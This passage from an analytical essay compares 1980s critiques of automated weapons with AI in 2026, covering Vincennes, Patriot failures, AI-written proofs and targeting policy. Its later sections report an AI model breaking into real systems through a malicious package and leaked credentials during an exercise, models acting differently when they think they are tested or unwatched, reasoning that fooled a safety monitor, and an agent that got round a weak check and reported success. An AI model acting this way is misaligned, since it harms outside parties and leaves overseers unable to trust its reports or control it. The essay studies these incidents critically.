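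| 9:54:43 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the plane |

All 290 people aboard the airliner died. The report that it was an F-14 probably came from a device that reads aircraft identification codes. The operator had to set the device's range by hand. He had set it to the distance of the airport, and the setting did not change as the airliner flew away. He received a military code once, perhaps from a plane on the ground, and mistook it for the airliner's.

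The investigators never satisfactorily explained the report of a descent. One operator reported it over the ship's internal circuit, eventually shouting, and three others supported him. Medical specialists suggested that he expected an attack and that his mind rejected whatever did not fit. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, puts more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Operators may have read the shrinking distance as a shrinking altitude. They may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American plane that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the American plane's descent.

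Captain Will Rogers exercised human control in every formal sense. He obtained permission from headquarters, had his crew broadcast warnings, held his fire at 20 miles although his air-defense adviser wanted to shoot, and turned the key himself. But everyone involved depended on the same few spoken reports. The large screens in front of Rogers showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude. Altitude appeared on small readouts, which Rogers habitually left to his operators, and he was concentrating on the gunboats. His adviser had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it. Headquarters knew only what the crew told it. Even the Pentagon first told the public that the plane had been diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out when Fogarty's findings appeared.

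CPSR's members had worried about an officer who sees only the word "attack" and has no time to find out what it is based on. Rogers was close to that position, since he had known of the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. But the critics expected a machine without common sense to supply the misleading word, and here people supplied it while the machine had the right answer. The shootdown fits DARPA's argument about overloaded crews at least as well as it fits the critics'. A program that compared the spoken reports with the radar track would have caught the mistake about altitude. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended something similar after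 the shootdown.

A fully automatic Aegis might have fired anyway. Standing guidance required ships in the Gulf to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe thought better information about the code or the altitude would probably not have changed the outcome, because the plane kept coming and did not answer warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, the decisive error was an assumption written down in advance, which was CPSR's main worry about automation, and a computer would have applied the same assumption faster.

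Rogers also had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate *Stark* with missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy afterward told its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Iran had missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. Still, the case for firing early is much weaker here than for a shield against nuclear attack. If firing wrongly kills 290 people and holding fire wrongly kills 37, as on the *Stark*, then under the rule for comparing the two harms, a captain should fire only when the chance of a real attack exceeds 290/327, or 89 percent. A captain would reasonably give his own crew more weight and might fear losing more than 37 of them, but even with equal losses on both sides, he would need to think an attack more likely than not.

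### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

Patriot failed in the opposite way on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, when a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When Patriot's radar finds an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later. It then examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection.

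The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment someone switched it on. To turn the count into seconds, it had to multiply by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, just as one third is in decimal (0.333...). The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the loss came to

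*3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds*

GAO's figures for the misplaced gate imply a missile speed of about 2,000 meters a second, which gives a shift of 687 meters.

| Hours since startup | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 meters |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 meters |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 meters |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 meters |

The radar loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half its width, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

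The Army already knew about the fault. Israeli crews had recorded their Patriots' performance, but American commanders declined to record theirs because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The Army's Patriot office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long, because it assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. GAO reports that the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, reports that the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but was not loaded into the battery's computer until after the attack. Both can be true, since the tape still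 had to be carried across the country in wartime.

Parnas had argued that software becomes reliable only through use and repair in the field, and Dhahran directly supports that, though it is only one case. Patriot's designers had expected it to shoot at aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so nobody had tested it for long runs, as GAO's *Mission-Critical Systems* (1992) notes. The arithmetic was harmless in short runs. Brian Smith's point about models also applies, because a proof that the program met a specification written for short runs would have missed the problem.

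But Dhahran does not show that such software is beyond repair. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the crisis and the war, and it had written a correction for this fault nine days before the attack. A defender of automation could fairly blame slow delivery and a vague warning, but SDI's programmers would not have had nine days to correct a fault. Human approval would not have helped at Dhahran either, because the system never showed the crew a target to approve. Even a working clock might not have saved the barracks. The physicist Theodore Postol told Congress in 1992 that film of the war indicated that Patriots had often missed.

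### From operator to supervisor

The Army came out of the Gulf War with great confidence in Patriot. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, did not share it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

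Patriot inherited the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant for nuclear war at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot mattered little, but Patriot works in lower airspace full of friendly planes. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode's rules too brittle for use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 it told crews not to use that mode. Crews later needed it against Scuds, which were too fast for any other mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but the Army cut training and put less experienced people at the consoles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12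 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow the wider air picture "have atrophied".

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several faults combined:

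- Patriot's computer recognized anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by rules broad enough to cover every type in the world. A Tornado descending toward its airfield fit them.
- The plane's identification transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the crew.
- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture.

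The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

Commanders responded by keeping Patriot's launchers on standby so that a person could check before one fired. In early April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of interference between radars. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Commanders had added a human decision without making sure that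 the person making it knew that readying a launcher could fire it.

Hawley explains that such supervision tends to fail because people watch badly when almost nothing happens and lose skills they rarely practice. When a case comes up that the machine can't handle, they have only seconds to work out what it has been doing. Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defense branch and asked for the study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew leaves the Army with "a de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

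These cases support the critics more strongly than the *Vincennes* does. A machine applied rules written years earlier to a plane the rules were not written for, and the people who might have stopped it had neither the time nor the independent information to do so. A crew trained to accept the computer's classification also falls well short of the collaborator the Pentagon promised Congress in 1984. But the failures were smaller and easier to contain than the ones CPSR feared, since neither shot set off a wider exchange.

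*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats brittleness and excessive trust as risks that distinguish weapons built on machine learning from older rule-based ones. The rule-based Patriot system had both problems, so the difference can only be one of degree.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

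Defenders of Patriot can cite good evidence from the Defense Science Board (2005), which called the system's missile defense a substantial success. The board found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage or death.

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriots shot down two of its planes, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But those two planes made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a system can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about a large share of what it shoots at. For example, a system that mistook one flight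 in 10,000 for a missile would have had about four false targets and nine real ones.

People made similar mistakes without a computer's advice. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

After the second shootdown the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the automatic design. Hawley also thinks that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried to approve each shot. Slowing the machine down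 for human judgment, as the critics proposed, can therefore also lead to deaths, and Dhahran gives some idea of how many.

Whether better engineering could remove the dilemma is in dispute. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settle the design early, and soldiers and sailors first try it when changes have become too expensive. On that view, these accidents were largely preventable. Jaffe's rejected indicator is good evidence for this, as is Patriot's trouble with identification signals, which had already shown up in exercises. But the study's one example of success is software that helped with the 2021 airlift from Kabul, and its users, like the staff at Pearl Harbor, did not have to decide within a minute whether to fire.

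Hawley agrees about procurement but doubts that it is the whole problem. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. After 2003 the Army changed its training, taught crews to question the system's classifications and added more checks before firing. Hawley reported that, as of 2017, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

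## Has later AI answered the technical objections?

Most critics in the 1980s were writing about programs whose rules people had written by hand. The leading AI systems of late 2026 learn from examples instead. The best known are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and images and can now write software, prove theorems and work on a single task for hours. Some of the old objections therefore apply to a method that engineers have largely abandoned. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another. Success does not always carry over either, since a language model's skill at everyday puzzles is weak evidence about the program that picks a missile's targets.

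### Common sense and perception

CPSR's members argued that common sense is hard to put into rules because the list of rules would never end. A language model does not need such a list. If you ask a current one about a slow plane towing an advertising banner past a warship, it will explain that the plane is probably harmless, even though nobody gave it a rule about banners.

They also expected unforeseen events to set off bizarre reactions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence against that. It compares people and models on 160 puzzles that ask for the most likely explanation of an event. People answered 79 percent correctly overall, but only 49 percent, about chance, on the puzzles that at least three-quarters of the models failed. The models mostly went wrong where people did, as we would expect if they used something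 like ordinary judgment.

Machine vision has also improved greatly. Shadows and glittering pebbles confused DARPA's land vehicle at walking pace, whereas driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through city traffic. But the taxis have detailed maps, and few people on those streets are trying to deceive them. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category of question about real scenes. On questions about which objects lay within a stated distance, it was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. On simulated scenes, people still did better than any model that had not been specially trained.

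The remaining weaknesses are odd. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 basic visual abilities, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them. But the models scored only 5 to 28 percent on counting, and all of them got the same 62 percent of the counting questions wrong. An air-defense system would get its count of approaching aircraft from radar software, so this failure might not matter there. Still, it shows that a machine can be better than people at judging distance and much worse at a task a child can do, so officers cannot safely guess its weak points from their own.

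Even a low error rate could be too high for some military work. In 1979, missile warning officers had to judge 78 possible threats to North America. A machine that was right 97 percent of the time would have misjudged about two of them.

Modern AI is also still brittle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that its performance often drops rapidly in conditions unlike its training data, even when a person wouldn't expect the difference to matter. In their example, a weapon is trained on many kinds of landscape, including tropical ones, but tested only in temperate Europe. As its developers tune it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics. Expert systems had gaps where nobody had written a rule, whereas in this case the engineers would create the gap themselves while improving the system, and they might not notice.

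Later AI has largely answered the objection about common sense, at least for situations that a model can read about or see clearly, but it has only weakened the objection about brittleness. It has left a third part of CPSR's case almost unanswered, because that part was about missing information. A better model might get a little more out of one ambiguous satellite report, but it could not make the radar's confirmation arrive sooner.

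### Proofs of whole programs

Parnas had seen mathematical proofs only of programs well under 500 lines long. The best-known advance since then is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program may do. The first proof that its code met its specification took 11 person-years (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). The kernel now runs in national security systems and mass-produced electric cars. At a hackers' conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody succeeded.

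For years the seL4 kernel was an exception, and Donaldson (2026) explains why in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. After the seL4 team added one feature, checking the kernel again took about a person-year. Proof length also seemed to grow with the square of the size of the statement to be proved. Donaldson spent a decade mainly on testing software because proofs had so little practical effect, and returned to proofs after the AI models of late 2025 turned out to be far better at writing them.

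The change has been very fast. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reported in February that AI agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. Asked whether AI could also prove the compiler correct, de Moura answered "Not yet". By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reported that an agent had proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a widely respected system for reasoning about programs that do several things at once.

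*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, October 2026) describes a proof of the whole xv6 kernel, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. The proof took 102 days with the help of AI agents and uncovered 11 bugs.

| Program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a compiler | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5 |
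| seL4, first proof | 8,500 | 200,000 | 24 |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 | 1,600,000 | 240 |

The xv6 proof is so long partly because it follows the compiled instructions and the hardware in great detail. That detail answers two more of Parnas's complaints. He said most proof techniques worked only for programs that do one thing at a time, but the xv6 proof covers eight processors running at once. He had also seen just one attempt to prove that a program would survive a hardware failure, and the xv6 proof shows that files stay consistent if the power goes off at any moment. However, the proof assumes that whatever is still running works properly, and nobody could assume that about a satellite that had just been hit.

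Parnas also pointed out that long proofs contain errors and that hardly anyone reads them. Today a separate program, the proof checker, examines every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it. Checkers can have bugs too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents helped expose some in Lean, a widely used checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the repair. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of the four and proved it consistent under close supervision.

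SDI's planners expected the system to need 10 million lines of code, which at xv6's ratio would require 2.4 billion lines of proof. That would have been absurd in 1985 but is now just very large. Tom Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. SDI would need about 13 times as many lines of proof. This estimate assumes that the proof grows in proportion to the code. If it grew with the square of the specification, engineers would have to divide the system into small parts that they could prove separately, which is more or less what the Eastport Study Group wanted for other reasons.

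*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) found that agents still fell short when they had to write and prove complete programs made of many modules. The xv6 work followed two months later, though with a great deal of human planning, so this limit may not be permanent. The objection that programs are too large to prove is much weaker than it was, and at the present pace it may not last.

### The wrong specification

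Parnas's last point about proofs was that a program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. Everyone who works on the new proofs seems to agree. Donaldson writes that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. Heiser writes that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem shows how much the choice of what to prove can leave out. If someone types a command that should print "hello world", the theorem guarantees that the machine will print nothing else, apart from some listed error messages, but not that it will print anything at all. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could easily check that by running the system. A missile defense that never fired would satisfy a specification that only ruled out wrong shots, and nobody could have run SDI against a real attack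 to see whether it fired at the right targets.

The proofs about the 123 libraries have a similar limit. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, they show that the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a particular computer. That is valuable because attackers often break in through such faults. But the proofs don't rule out failures like the one at Dhahran, where the Patriot computer kept running and looked for the Scud in the wrong place.

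*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports cases from security software that AI agents had written and proved. One program for a new kind of encryption passed its proof but was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. Another swapped two parts of a calculation for making secret keys, and the proof did not reveal the error. In a third case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

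AI can help people find such mistakes. Vero lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors in the benchmark's own specifications. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways to use language models to find where a program breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave, and the simplest ones worked best. These methods work because the missing rule is already implicit in the code or in what programmers generally know. The designers of the 1960 warning radar could perhaps have used such a tool to learn about echoes from the moon, which physicists understood, but not to learn what a decoy that an enemy had designed in secret would look like.

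Major Worden of the SDI office was right that machines would one day write and debug the software, but people would still have had to tell them what an attack looks like. That objection still holds, and it matters more now that proving software correct takes little effort.

### Testing a system that may notice the test

Parnas thought nobody could test SDI realistically, and Brian Smith added that a simulator contains only what its designers have thought of. Current models raise another difficulty, because they can classify a situation as real or simulated.

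Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. In each, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that all this was simulated. Anthropic's staff later restarted it from various points in the episode and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might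 do harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In 2026 the model explained away plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. The reverse happened in the false alarm of November 1979, when officers doubted a simulated attack because their real sensors showed nothing.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. The testers had never set an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and that also could not be solved using the permitted targets. Smith would have recognized the problem, since the testers had not imagined this situation and so had not tested for it.

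Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that the setting was simulated. Because it was simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for a real setting. A Patriot battery ran the same program in an exercise as in combat. But if a model acts differently when it takes a situation for a test, its test results may not predict its behavior in the field.

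In Anthropic's defense, the models were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and properly isolated computers would have prevented the incidents. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. No 1980s program left as much evidence. But records, however many there are, are reassuring only about situations like the ones they cover, and Anthropic itself calls representative testing an open research problem.

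Militaries now test some weapons in war. Russia has used the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, widely in Ukraine, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that it reportedly uses AI to choose targets. Engineers can study failures and change the software between uses, while the enemy adapts too. This is much closer to the history of use and repair that Parnas wanted than anything available to SDI. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments may look for conflicts in which to try out their weapons.

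Wood and colleagues observe that armed forces keep many details of their newest systems secret, so outsiders can say little about how well such systems hold up against opponents who keep adapting. The objection about testing is weaker than it was in 1985 for weapons that are used often in combat and whose failures do limited harm. It still applies in full to a system that has to work the first time in a kind of war nobody has fought, and it is somewhat stronger for a system that reacts to being tested.

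### Readable reasons

DARPA expected expert systems to explain themselves by listing the rules they had used, but for large systems the lists would have been too long to read. Language models seem to have solved that problem. Many write out their reasoning in ordinary English before they act and can summarize it on request. Wood and colleagues describe a product from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. The company claims that officers can ask the product in plain English to clarify its recommendations, much as DARPA had hoped the fleet commander would by the early 1990s.

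A list of fired rules was a complete record of how an older program reached its result, even if the result was wrong about the enemy. A language model's written reasoning is a less reliable explanation because it is more text from the same model and is not guaranteed to match whatever produced the action.

When Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* appeared in July 2026, the company thought its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise, as the models had repeatedly stated in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis. Investigators had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the episode, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.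 The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automatic supervisor. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as if nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, including ones that can block actions as they happen, did catch this kind of behavior.

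Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how the most capable models reach their answers. Investigators would have learned much less about these incidents without it, but it is of little use to someone with a minute to decide. The incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and people worked out how useful the reasoning was as evidence only weeks afterward.

DARPA's other safeguard was quick correction, which was easier with rule-based systems because an engineer who found a bad rule could delete it. Anthropic searched its models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. More training on good behavior did reduce the problem, and Anthropic's newest models show less of it. An officer in the field who sees a model repeat a mistake can add an instruction, but only the developer can retrain the model, and nobody can identify the line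 that was wrong. The critics' doubts about explanation and correction still stand, and DARPA's answer to them is in some ways harder to give now than it was in 1983.

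## Do today's rules on human control settle the question?

In 1984, Ashton Carter worked out how little time a missile shield would leave for a decision. In November 2012, as deputy secretary of defense, he issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

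The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. Under the directive, a commander may exercise judgment hours before a weapon fires, when deciding whether to send it out. Congress set a stricter rule in 1987, when it required an affirmative human decision before a boost-phase defense could open fire.

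### What the directive requires

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has switched it on, and it still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

A new autonomous weapon normally goes through these steps:

1. Before full development begins, three senior officials confirm that the design leaves room for human judgment. They also confirm that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that otherwise it will break off or ask an operator.
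2. Engineers test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behavior that nobody anticipated.
3. Before it goes into service, senior officials check the test results, the training and the displays. They also check that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct faults found later.
4. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the review starts again.

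The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Some of these requirements would have helped in the 1980s and afterward. One is quick reprogramming, which DARPA wanted for the radar that lost four aircraft at once. Another is that displays must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 without knowing that one would fire needed that information.

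However, the Department of Defense exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they aim at equipment rather than people. These weapons are exempt because they have the least time to wait for a person, and they still have to pass the ordinary tests. But Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption, and Patriot shot down two friendly planes in 2003 while crews were supervising it. A new weapon of the same kind could therefore skip the senior review.

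Outsiders also cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notice of any waiver.

### How much judgment is "appropriate"?

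The Pentagon left the word "appropriate" vague on purpose. In a 2018 paper, the US government called it "a flexible term" and argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is a fair defense, because a rule strict enough for a staff officer with hours to decide would leave a ship unable to defend itself against a missile 20 seconds away. Human Rights Watch (2023) still criticized the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity. A standard that depends entirely on context is hard to break, since almost any amount of judgment can be called appropriate afterward.

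Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. A person has chosen the target, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the commander's one decision covers targets that no one has seen in their new positions. It is also unclear whether the commander is responsible if a drone then hits something it should not. The 1987 law has the same gap, since it sets no limit on how old the decision to fire can be.

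On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. A yearly review makes sense because the 2023 text is older than the AI agents that armed forces now want to use. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would protect American troops if the revision compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

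Congress began writing its own rules that month, in the annual defense bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate committee's draft, which keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses, which would give engineers some of the history of use and repair that Parnas thought trust depended on. The senators want the Pentagon's operational testing office to check whether the weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

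| Rule | What it covers | What a person must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 224 (1987) | Missile defense in the boost and post-boost phases | Decide to start firing | Law |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Exercise "appropriate" judgment, perhaps long before firing | Pentagon policy; Trump ordered an update in June 2026 |
| Senate committee's draft | Autonomous weapons and military AI | The same, with the means to supervise and stop the weapon | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
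| House committee's draft | The same, and software that recommends targets | Mostly for the Pentagon to decide | Approved in committee, June 2026 |

The Senate draft is mostly based on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, so the draft is not meant to hold the technology back.

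### Software that recommends targets

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and the last row of the table concerns the large gap this leaves. A program that draws up a list of targets and leaves the firing to people is a decision aid, as DARPA's fleet planner would have been, so the directive does not cover it.

The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and recommends moves. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven has included Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024, and that commanders can now ask for a list of targets of a given type, such as radar stations. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every American combatant command was using Maven by March 2026.

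The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran and used AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer approving each one. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. The pace still limits how much checking is possible, and the limit tightens as the software proposes targets faster while the number of officers stays the same.

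The evidence on how closely people check a computer's answers is thin, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the matter. A Pentagon official told CNN that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), however, warns that short decision times, long target lists and the authoritative look of a computer's answer encourage people to defer to the computer. None of these sources measures how long officers spent reviewing the answers or how often they rejected them.

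The most specific testimony comes from Israeli intelligence officers, who told the magazine +972 in 2024 about Lavender, a program that marked suspected militants in Gaza. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although officers believed the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently. If the officers were right, a person approved every strike, but about 100 of every 1,000 names would have been mistakes, and the check would have caught only those that were women.

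Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research group, makes a related point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In the older way of planning strikes, many specialists worked on the same plan and checked one another. A program that does all their work removes those checks, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. The approving officer may then be the only person who looks at the target.

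The House draft would have the Pentagon write guidelines for software that recommends targets or "materially" influences decisions to use force. This scope fits the evidence better than the present boundary does. Retired general David Deptula, who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. This is a good legal distinction, but in practice a tired officer who approves everything on the screen can turn AI that supports those decisions into AI that controls them.

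### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because the law leaves so much open, part of the argument in 2026 was about contracts. In January, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to remove the terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these measures and calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

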